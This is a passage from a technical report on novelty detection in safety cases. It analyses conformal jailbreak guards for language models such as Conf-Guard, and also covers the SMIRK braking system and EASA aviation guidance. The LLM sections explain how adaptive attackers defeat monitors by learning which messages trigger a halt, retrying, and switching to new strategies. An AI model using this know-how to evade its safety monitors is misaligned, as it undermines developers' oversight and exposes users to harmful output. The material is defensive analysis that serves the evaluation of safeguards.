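Dust and new packaging change a detector's inputs by accident, but people who attack a language model choose their inputs and can keep trying until one gets past the detector. They usually want a jailbreak, in which the model produces harmful output its developer trained it to refuse. Many now attempt this over a whole conversation instead of in a single message.

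In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) describe a guard that scores a conversation as it unfolds and halts it if the score becomes too suspicious. They calibrate the guard on malicious conversations, so their guarantee does limit how often the guard misses an attack. But the guarantee still depends on new attacks being exchangeable with those in the calibration set, and an attacker who wants to beat the guard has good reason to behave differently.

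### Halting a conversation in time

After each user message, the model drafts a response, and Conf-Guard calculates a safety score for the conversation so far. A low score suggests a jailbreak. If the score is at or below a threshold, Conf-Guard withholds the draft and ends the conversation. Otherwise, the user sees the draft and can write again.

To set the threshold, the developer needs n malicious conversations, each with its first harmful response labeled. For each conversation, the developer finds the lowest score up to and including that response. Any threshold at or above this score would have halted the conversation in time. The developer then sorts these n scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold, where k is γ(n + 1) rounded up and γ is the share of attacks that the guard should stop.

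With 39 conversations and γ = 95%, k is 38, so the threshold would have halted at least 38 of the 39 in time. A new attack gets through only if its low point is above the threshold. If the new conversation is exchangeable with the others, the probability of that is at most 2/40, or 5%, by the rank argument.

The paper's theorem gives the general result:

Suppose the calibration conversations and a new malicious conversation are exchangeable, labels included, and the developer chose the score independently of all of them. Then, with probability at least γ, the guard halts the new conversation before the user sees a harmful response.

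This guarantee is marginal, so it averages over calibration sets as well as attacks. It also counts an attack as stopped if the model never gives a harmful response. That is sensible, but it means the limit applies to the model and the guard together. In one test set, only about 51% of attacks succeeded when the guard was apparently stopping none of them, so a guard that did nothing would meet a target of stopping 45% of attacks. A developer who replaces the model has to calibrate again.

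As with other warning systems calibrated on dangers, a poor score leads to more false alarms. Here the false alarms are false refusals, and the false-refusal rate is the share of harmless conversations that the guard halts.

Zhang and colleagues use two kinds of score. One is based on an existing classifier's estimate of the probability of a jailbreak. The other is a novelty score, based on the average distance between the latest response and the five most similar responses in a collection of harmless conversations. If a developer calibrated the novelty score on other harmless conversations, it would have the usual limit on false alarms, whereas calibrating it on attacks limits misses instead.

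The guard can add the two scores, halt when either crosses its threshold, or halt only when both do. If it requires both, each score must flag 97.5% of attacks to guarantee that the guard stops 95%, because an attack gets through if either score misses it.

### Attack success at 5% false refusals

To get enough labelled conversations, the researchers had one language model attack another, using 13 published strategies on ten topics. They made one collection with Google's Gemini models and another with OpenAI's GPT models. For a third, they had a Gemini model respond to prompts written by human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each collection had a version in which the responding model behaved normally and one in which the researchers instructed it to comply with harmful requests.

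The researchers tested the guard on six sets of conversations, with six classifiers when it could read the model's draft and seven when it could see only the user's messages and earlier responses. Across these 78 combinations, they found no violation of the guarantee beyond what chance would explain. This is good evidence that the software works but weak evidence about new attacks, because the calibration and test conversations came from the same collections, where exchangeability was a reasonable assumption.

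The table shows how many attacks succeeded when the guard could read the drafts and halted about 5% of harmless conversations. For each collection, the researchers used separate data to choose the classifier and the method for combining scores. The last column shows the highest attack success rate that the target γ allowed at that setting.

| Attacks | Responding model | Attacks that succeeded | Limit set by the target |
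|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Normal | 10.1% | 26.5% |
| Gemini | Compliant | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT | Normal | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT | Compliant | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Human-written | Normal | 19.8% | 42.5% |
| Human-written | Compliant | 47.2% | 55.5% |

The 3.4% rate is slightly above its limit, but it represents only 7 of 208 attacks, so chance can easily explain the difference. Some other rates are far below their limits, partly because some ways of combining scores stop more attacks than the target requires.

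The human-written attacks were much harder to stop. With a compliant model, 47.2% succeeded, give or take about 10 percentage points, since the test set contained only 89 attacks. Conf-Guard improved on the best existing classifier, which on its own let through 56.2% at the same false-refusal rate. But even when the guard was allowed to refuse 15% of harmless conversations, 19% of these attacks succeeded. A developer who wanted a 95% guarantee for such attacks would have to accept a false-refusal rate of more than 15%.

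The limits in the table are guarantees only if the developer fixes the target beforehand. The researchers found these targets by searching for the setting that gave 5% false refusals, but they advise users to choose γ based on their tolerance for risk. Choosing it after seeing the calibration results would repeat the mistake Lin and Bansal made with their count of collisions.

### Fifteen malicious conversations

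Malicious conversations are harder to collect than harmless ones, so the researchers also tested small calibration sets. They used 15, 30, 45 and 60 conversations from the Gemini collection with the compliant model, and compared the results with those from the full set of 416. The guarantee held in each case, and they write that it holds "regardless of the size of the calibration dataset".

A guard based on 15 conversations is not useful if its target is above 15/16, or 93.75%, because it ends every conversation before the first response.

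As with the hospital's ten calibration images, an unlucky calibration set can give worse results than the average. The researchers acknowledge this variation. They drew 200 calibration sets of each size from 5 to 100, in steps of five, and the results varied less as the sets grew.

### The pool of attackers

Zhang and colleagues argue that exchangeability is a much weaker assumption than people may think. It requires the conversations to be exchangeable, but not the messages within them. If a developer repeatedly picks an attacker at random from a fixed pool and asks for the best possible attempt, the conversations are exchangeable even if each attacker changes tactics from one message to the next. The researchers consider this realistic because a developer could hire randomly selected red teams to produce the calibration set.

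They are right about the messages, and their point corrects a real misunderstanding. But hiring red teams at random only makes the calibration conversations exchangeable with one another. The theorem applies only if the next real attack also comes from the same pool in the same way, and developers can't ensure this because they don't choose who attacks their product.

Even if the pool contains the right attackers, a developer may sample them in the wrong proportions. If five of 100 attackers always beat the guard and the other 95 always fail, a developer who samples them evenly will measure a 5% success rate. If those five then attack 20 times as often as the others, they account for 100 of every 195 attacks, and the success rate is 51%.

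The calibration conversations take place before the threshold exists, and so before the guard has stopped anyone. Once it is running, an attacker can learn which messages end a conversation, then start another and avoid them, so the same people may produce different conversations from those used in calibration. In the published experiments, the attacking model received a topic, a strategy and the conversation so far. Its published instructions contain nothing about Conf-Guard's scores or threshold, and the human red-teamers wrote their prompts for earlier research. The 78 combinations therefore did not test how the guard performs against someone trying to beat it.

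The guarantee also applies to one conversation, but an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 40% of the time. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have had just under a 7% chance of success, so a guard that stopped about 93% of attempts would still let about half of these attackers through.

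Jailbreak attempts are unlikely to be independent, because attackers learn from failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attackers broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) illustrates how much an attacker's knowledge of a defence can matter. Of 49 attacks that fooled one safety classifier, a second classifier that the attacker had not targeted flagged 37. In a separate test with closely related classifiers, an attacker with full access to both fooled the pair on 11 of 20 prompts. The two tests used different models, so their rates are not directly comparable. But a detection rate measured against attackers who ignore part of a defence is a poor guide to the rate against attackers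 who take that part into account.

### When a fifth of attacks are new

Suppose a guard misses 5% of attacks like those in its calibration set. A new kind of attack then appears, which the guard misses 80% of the time, and it soon makes up a fifth of all attacks. The overall miss rate becomes:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%

The guard still performs as promised on the old attacks, but four-fifths of the successful attacks now use the new method. If other attackers copy it until it makes up half of all attacks, the miss rate rises to 42.5%, and if everyone adopts it, the rate reaches 80%. Accidental changes, such as dust on a lens, may make detection harder or easier, but attackers tend to move towards whatever the guard misses.

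Zhang and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem. They calibrated on ten of the 13 strategies and tested on attacks using only the other three. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, such as with one small classifier of user prompts. They conclude that the guard can be "quite robust" to such changes. That may be fair for the strategies they held out, but all 13 were already public, and the same model carried out the attacks in both groups. A person who invents a strategy to beat the guard could produce a much larger change.

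In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on attacks that people had shared online over ten months in 2023. They reconstructed part of the timeline from users' votes on a jailbreak website. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later. They assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or weren't trying to beat it, so the increase came from ordinary changes in what people shared.

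With both detectors set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, the one retrained weekly missed 0.3% of attacks over the period, compared with 4% for the fixed one. Retraining used the detector's own verdicts as labels, so it needed no new human labelling. This worked because the attacks changed gradually enough for the detector to recognise most of the new ones. Piet and colleagues warn that the method fails for completely new attacks. If the detector labels a successful attack as harmless, retraining teaches it to let that attack through.

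Conf-Guard's developers say a main limitation is that new jailbreak techniques keep appearing. They suggest that later work could try existing methods for handling changes in the data, including reweighting. Reweighting can correct for an attack in the calibration set that has become more common, but not for one that is missing from the set.

Estimating the weights can fail too. Leong trained a simple model to distinguish old inputs from new ones, using the vectors that safety classifiers compute from text. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated the two groups perfectly and gave every calibration example the same minimum weight. The method then behaved as if the examples had not been reweighted, with no warning. Compressing each vector to 32 numbers raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another, but Leong measured this for only one type of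 change. Leong presents the method as a heuristic without a guarantee.

### Looking for new attack methods

A developer can also try to detect new kinds of attack. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui et al., 2026) uses conformal p-values for this, with known attacks as the normal inputs. Its monitor uses the attacked model's internal activations to compare each prompt with past examples of every known attack method. For each method, it averages the evidence that the last ten prompts did not come from that method. It raises an alarm only if this average stays high for every known method for three steps in a row, so a switch from one known attack to another will usually not trigger it.

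The researchers used eleven attack methods and four language models, and hid one method at a time. Each test stream contained 500 prompts from a known method, followed by 500 from the hidden one. The monitor detected the change in 46% of these streams, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected it in 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that contained a single known method. The streams contained only attacks, so a developer would first need a way to separate attacks from ordinary use.

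Hidden methods were harder to detect when they resembled a known one. Even if the existing guard stops most attacks that use the known method, it may miss these, because an attack can resemble a known method in one model's internal representations and still be scored as safe by the guard's classifier.

Qian and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the detection rate, but it holds only if the new attack differs enough from every known method. With ten known methods and the ten-prompt window, their formula guarantees 95% detection only if the average evidence against each method exceeds the alarm threshold by at least 57% of its maximum possible value. Their abstract limits the claim to new sources that are "well separated from all known sources".

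### Two ways to state the guarantee

The abstract of *Conf-Guard* omits the exchangeability condition, describing a guarantee that "formally ensures a user-specified percentage of attacks is successfully blocked". The paper includes the condition in its theorem, defends it at length and acknowledges that new techniques may break it, so a careful reader will not be misled. But someone writing a safety case could easily copy the sentence from the abstract. The accurate claim is that the guard blocks the chosen percentage on average, for attacks exchangeable with those in the calibration set.

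The abstract also calls the guarantee "distribution-free", which a reader could mistake for a promise that it survives a change in the attacks.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) state the assumption when they introduce their calibration data, which must be "drawn exchangeably from the same distribution as the deployment data". Their basic rule for limiting misses is mathematically equivalent to Conf-Guard's. They also offer a calibration-conditional version and explain that the basic one is weaker. They promise no particular detection rate in their abstract.

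They tested the limit on misses only with incorrect answers to mathematics problems, where nobody was trying to fool the monitor. For harmful conversations, they limited false alarms instead. The monitor's detection rate stayed below 80% on recorded attacks by human red-teamers.

Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor is only as robust to attack as the classifier that supplies its score. This warning is adequate for a limit on false alarms. A new attack can lower the detection rate, but the limit still holds because the scores of harmless conversations don't change. The warning is too weak for a limit on misses, since a new attack can invalidate that guarantee.

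## What safety cases ask of novelty detectors

To use a novelty detector in a safety case, an engineer has to turn its test results into a claim that someone else can check. Few complete safety cases for machine-learning systems are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. The team released both the software and the safety case for others to study, but warned against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

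The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York procedure for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. AMLAS requires 34 items of evidence. The case covers only a car travelling at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### An alarm that stops the brakes

SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. When it finds one, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, the novelty detector checks that part of the image, and a few simple rules then check, for example, that the pedestrian is not flying. If nothing looks wrong, the car brakes.

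In SMIRK, a novelty alarm prevents braking and leaves the driver in control, whereas in the earlier driving examples an alarm made the car more cautious. If the detector misses a novel input, the car can brake hard for a harmless object, and a false alarm can keep it from braking for a pedestrian. SMIRK does not use a conformal limit on false alarms, which would be valuable because it would limit how often the detector rejects pedestrians like those in the calibration set.

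The safety case treats needless braking, or "ghost braking", as a serious hazard because the driver cannot counteract it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed. The two main requirements for the component are therefore to identify pedestrians and to "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data".

The novelty detector is the main evidence for the second requirement. It cannot help with the first, because it runs only after the network has detected a pedestrian. If the network fails to detect someone in fog, the novelty detector never receives the image.

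An earlier version, which examined the whole image, might have detected the fog. It gave promising results for nightfall and heavy fog but could not pick out small unfamiliar objects against the background, so the team switched to examining only the area around the supposed pedestrian.

### A threshold set with cylinders

SMIRK's detector scores an image by how poorly an autoencoder reconstructs it, much like one of the detectors in Cai and Koutsoukos's rain experiment. The development data contained three simulated pedestrians and a cylinder as an example of a non-pedestrian object.

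Borg and colleagues set the threshold at 0.004, where the detector rejected about as many validation images as there were outliers in the validation set. Cylinders appeared in 0.23% of the development images. If the share was the same in the validation set, about 64 of its 27,843 images contained cylinders.

If all 64 cylinders scored higher than every pedestrian, this rule would reject every cylinder and no pedestrians. If 10 cylinders had low scores, the detector would reject 10 pedestrians instead, missing 16% of cylinders and rejecting about 0.04% of pedestrians. The rule is a sensible way to find a working threshold, but it doesn't fix either error rate in advance.

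The autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians when they were close to the car. The team attributed this to a shortage of close-up training images and turned the detector off for objects less than 10 metres away. A cut-off of 30 metres would have made it more accurate but left it inactive for more of the approach.

### Spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids

The team used four other shapes from the simulator's catalogue for the tests. The developers used spheres and cones in their own tests, and engineers from a different company ran the final tests with cubes and pyramids. Each shape crossed the road in 20 scenarios, from the left or right and at ten distances.

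Testing on shapes that played no part in setting the threshold was good practice. In the developers' tests, the network alone made 444 false detections within 80 metres, mostly by mistaking cones and spheres for people. The novelty detector reduced these to 13. In the final tests, it reduced them from 330 to 23. In all the remaining errors, the network had detected a real pedestrian but marked their position inaccurately, so braking would have been the right response.

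These results provide less evidence about some shapes than others. In the final tests, about half of the network's false detections were pyramids and about half were children, so few if any cubes reached the novelty detector.

The team then tested the complete system in 13 scenarios with shapes and repeated each once with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape. Even if these 26 runs had been independent random draws, they would show, with 95% confidence, only that it brakes for fewer than about 11% of such shapes.

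SMIRK's safety case allows at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres, but sets no maximum miss rate for novel objects. Images with pedestrians count towards the 1,000, so the result depends on how many shapes the testers include. In the developers' tests, the network alone made about four false detections per 1,000 images and failed. If images without pedestrians had been a tenth as common, the rate would have been about 0.6 per 1,000, and SMIRK would have met the limit without a novelty detector.

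The tests support the claim that, in this simulator, SMIRK does not brake for spheres, cubes, cones or pyramids crossing a rural road in daylight. The requirement is much broader and covers any input unlike the training data. Borg and colleagues give an animal as an example of something the network might mistake for a person, but they did not test one. They acknowledge that the diversity of their negative examples is "very limited" and that their simulated world contains only what they put there. A reader who saw only the requirement and the word "passed" could easily conclude that the detector rejects unfamiliar objects in general.

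### The construction worker

The detector also rejected real pedestrians. In the final tests, the network alone missed pedestrians in 165 of 92,592 images taken within 50 metres. With the novelty detector, misses rose to 2,927, or 3.2%. The safety case allowed 7%, so SMIRK passed.

In their own tests, the developers had seen little sign of this increase, as the detector added only 20 misses in 61,845 images. The pedestrians in those tests were a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual. In the final tests, they were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

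The published results for men, women and children show where the extra misses came from:

| Simulated pedestrian | Detected images that the novelty detector rejected |
|---|---|
| Construction worker | 2,546 |
| Child | 203 |
| Businesswoman | 13 |

All these rejections were within 50 metres. Each pedestrian appeared in the same 616 scenarios, so the construction worker should account for about a third of the images at that distance, or roughly 31,000. The detector rejected about 8% of them, so the rate for this pedestrian alone is above the 7% limit.

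Borg and colleagues call children "the most troublesome slice of data" and show that the miss rate for children within 50 metres was only 0.81%. The same check would have failed for the construction worker, but they do not report it. Their log of known problems mentions partly hidden pedestrians and distant children, but not the construction worker.

SMIRK braked in all 25 test scenarios with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker, so the rejections did not prevent braking there. It still hit two other pedestrians, who started 15 and 20 metres away. But one bad image can matter, because once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, even if later images look normal.

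A conformal threshold would not have solved this problem. The development data did not include the construction worker, so a false-alarm limit calibrated on its three pedestrians would not have covered him. By this report's definition he was a novel input, even though the team had listed road workers among the pedestrians it expected SMIRK to encounter.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to illustrate three kinds of out-of-distribution input. A Chinese sign is outside the intended conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may contain too few examples for the car to learn it. The car may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers trained the model.

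A detector may reasonably flag all three, but the right response can differ. SMIRK's detector correctly flagged the construction worker as unlike its training data, but the car still needed to brake for him. A test that counts only how often the detector flags novel inputs would score rejections like this one as successes.

### Monitoring in aircraft

In aviation, the usual response to an alarm is to warn the crew or switch to another system, so a missed detection can leave a pilot relying on a system that no longer works. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper, which is not yet binding, covers systems that assist people or work with them and describes the evidence the agency expects to ask for.

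A company seeking approval must define the conditions in which its machine-learning component is meant to work. It should then provide one or more of the following:

- monitoring that detects inputs outside those conditions
- a way for the component to keep working when they occur
- a way to keep the aircraft safe when the whole system is outside its intended conditions

A separate objective is for the system to monitor both the range and the distribution of its inputs. Checking the range can be simple. If a component is designed for altitudes below 3,000 metres, a reading of 3,500 metres is out of range. A change in distribution may be visible only over many inputs. For example, sun glare might appear in 30% of the camera's images instead of the expected 2%, even though the camera is designed to cope with glare and each image would be acceptable on its own.

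EASA acknowledges that monitoring images and language is much harder than monitoring a few sensor readings, and suggests that an out-of-distribution detector could help. Its monitoring objectives don't set a maximum miss rate for the detector or specify novel inputs for testing it. But when an application needs a numerical safety assessment, EASA asks for conservative estimates of how often the component will fail. If missing unsuitable inputs is one of the relevant failures, the applicant would also have to estimate how often that happens.

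EASA will also initially refuse machine-learning components that need either of the two highest levels of development assurance, which normally apply when a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Its reasons include limited experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of its harder objectives.

The rules are still changing. EASA has since published Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 "Proposed". The agency has also begun a rulemaking project to turn the guidance into regulation, and the project's terms name Issue 02 as its basis. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out a general framework, and that the agency planned a second one in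 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

### The probability of undetected novelty

EASA's earlier work with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, comes closer to requiring a miss rate. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, consider a camera system that looks for other aircraft. They say engineers should carefully quantify the "residual probability" that the novelty detector misses out-of-distribution data.

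The probability that an image is novel and undetected is the right quantity to ask about, but to calculate it the engineers must also know or assume how common novel images are and what they will look like. Suppose one image in 1,000 is outside the expected distribution. The probability is 1 in 10,000 if the detector misses 10% of such images, but 8 in 10,000 if they are of a kind that it misses 80% of the time.

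The report's monitoring section gives neither figure for the aircraft detector and sets no maximum for the result. Daedalean kept the section on full-system integration confidential. Corrected benchmark metrics, like those Novello and colleagues proposed for certification, would not be enough either, because someone still has to choose the novel images.

The report also analyses what happens when the aircraft detector fails. If it stops working and warns the pilot, Cima and colleagues class the failure as minor. If it stops without a warning while another aircraft poses a threat, they class the failure as hazardous. For a fully autonomous aircraft, they class the same silent failure as catastrophic. In aviation, more serious failures must be rarer, so engineers could use this kind of analysis to set a maximum miss rate for a monitor meant to give the warning. They would still need to estimate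 how often the conditions that cause the failure arise.

Several kinds of monitor could contribute. The simplest check known conditions, such as altitude and time of day. Others measure brightness or contrast across the whole image or in parts of it, since glare in one corner can hide an aircraft there. Cima and colleagues warn that people may leave important conditions off the list of what to check. Learned detectors can pick up more complicated differences, but it is harder to explain what they measure. Most of these monitors reduce an image to a few numbers, so they can miss differences that the numbers do not capture, as Cima and colleagues point out.

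In an internal demonstration, a network trained to find aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotors sit on a roughly cone-shaped part. An engineer listing unusual weather and lighting conditions would probably not have thought to test traffic cones.

Cima and colleagues also argue that a good monitor cannot make up for a poorly understood network. Recognising every unsafe situation may be as hard as the original task, and the safe response is not always obvious. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but stopping on a runway may be dangerous. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, and the network could still fail too often to do its job.

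One automated taxiing system has a novelty detector that can stop the aircraft, but its designers regarded the detector as "not a trusted component" and did not rely on it for safety. The system also compares the aircraft's position with satellite and inertial navigation, and checks the network's estimate of the runway centreline against a conventional vision program. A safety case for such a system would not need to claim a miss rate for the novelty detector, because the argument would rest on the other checks.

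For the aircraft detector, by contrast, Cima and colleagues treat novelty detection as essential, because the network's performance guarantees apply only to data from the expected distribution. They recommend that the network, the tracking software and the novelty detector together meet a high assurance level, and that the novelty detector undergo a statistical analysis similar to the network's. This approach requires stronger evidence about the novel inputs the detector misses than the taxiing design does.

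### Comparing the evidence

The three documents have different purposes, since one is a finished safety case, one is a regulator's guidance and one is a technical study. They also differ in what they ask of a novelty detector:

| | Borg and colleagues | EASA, Issue 02 | Cima and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a maximum miss rate? | No, only a limit on false detections per image | Not in the monitoring objectives | No, but engineers should estimate the probability of undetected novelty |
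| Which novel inputs count? | In the tests, four simple shapes | Anything outside the defined conditions | Anything outside the expected distribution |
| Who chooses them? | The developers, from a simulator's catalogue | The applicant, by defining the conditions | The engineers, through the system's requirements |
| Who checks conditions in use? | The novelty detector | Onboard monitors, the operator and the applicant | Onboard monitors, including the novelty detector |

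Borg and colleagues have the most concrete evidence, but it covers the fewest kinds of novelty. The aviation documents cover far more kinds, but let the applicant decide which tests would be convincing. An applicant could meet the wording of EASA's monitoring objective with a detector tested only on fog, and an assessor would have to judge whether that was enough.

The last row of the table is a particular weakness for SMIRK. Its safety case has to argue that the system will still meet its requirements during operation, and this argument relies on built-in safety checks, chiefly the novelty detector. If the detector misses an unfamiliar object, nothing else the argument relies on would reveal that conditions had changed. This would matter on a real road, though it matters little in a simulator, where the team controls everything that appears.

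Hodge and colleagues describe a fuller approach, in which a system should keep checking whether it meets its safety requirements during use and log any violations that would invalidate the safety case. The developers should also decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm, both immediately and in the longer term. For example, a vehicle might slow down after a novelty alarm, and the developers might later collect more data or change the model. This would help with faults that appear only after approval, such as a camera mounting that gradually works loose.

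Under EASA's guidance, the operator monitors whether people are using the system safely, while the applicant studies data from daily operation, including any drift from the inputs it originally assumed. The system must record the output of its monitors, and the recordings should let investigators reconstruct the system's inputs and actions before an accident.

These recordings could also provide evidence about the detector's misses that was not available before approval. Reviewers could inspect a random sample of the inputs that raised no alarm and count how many the detector should have flagged. The operator would need to keep ordinary inputs as well as those around a detected problem, because a log of only alarms and accidents would omit the novel inputs that nobody noticed.
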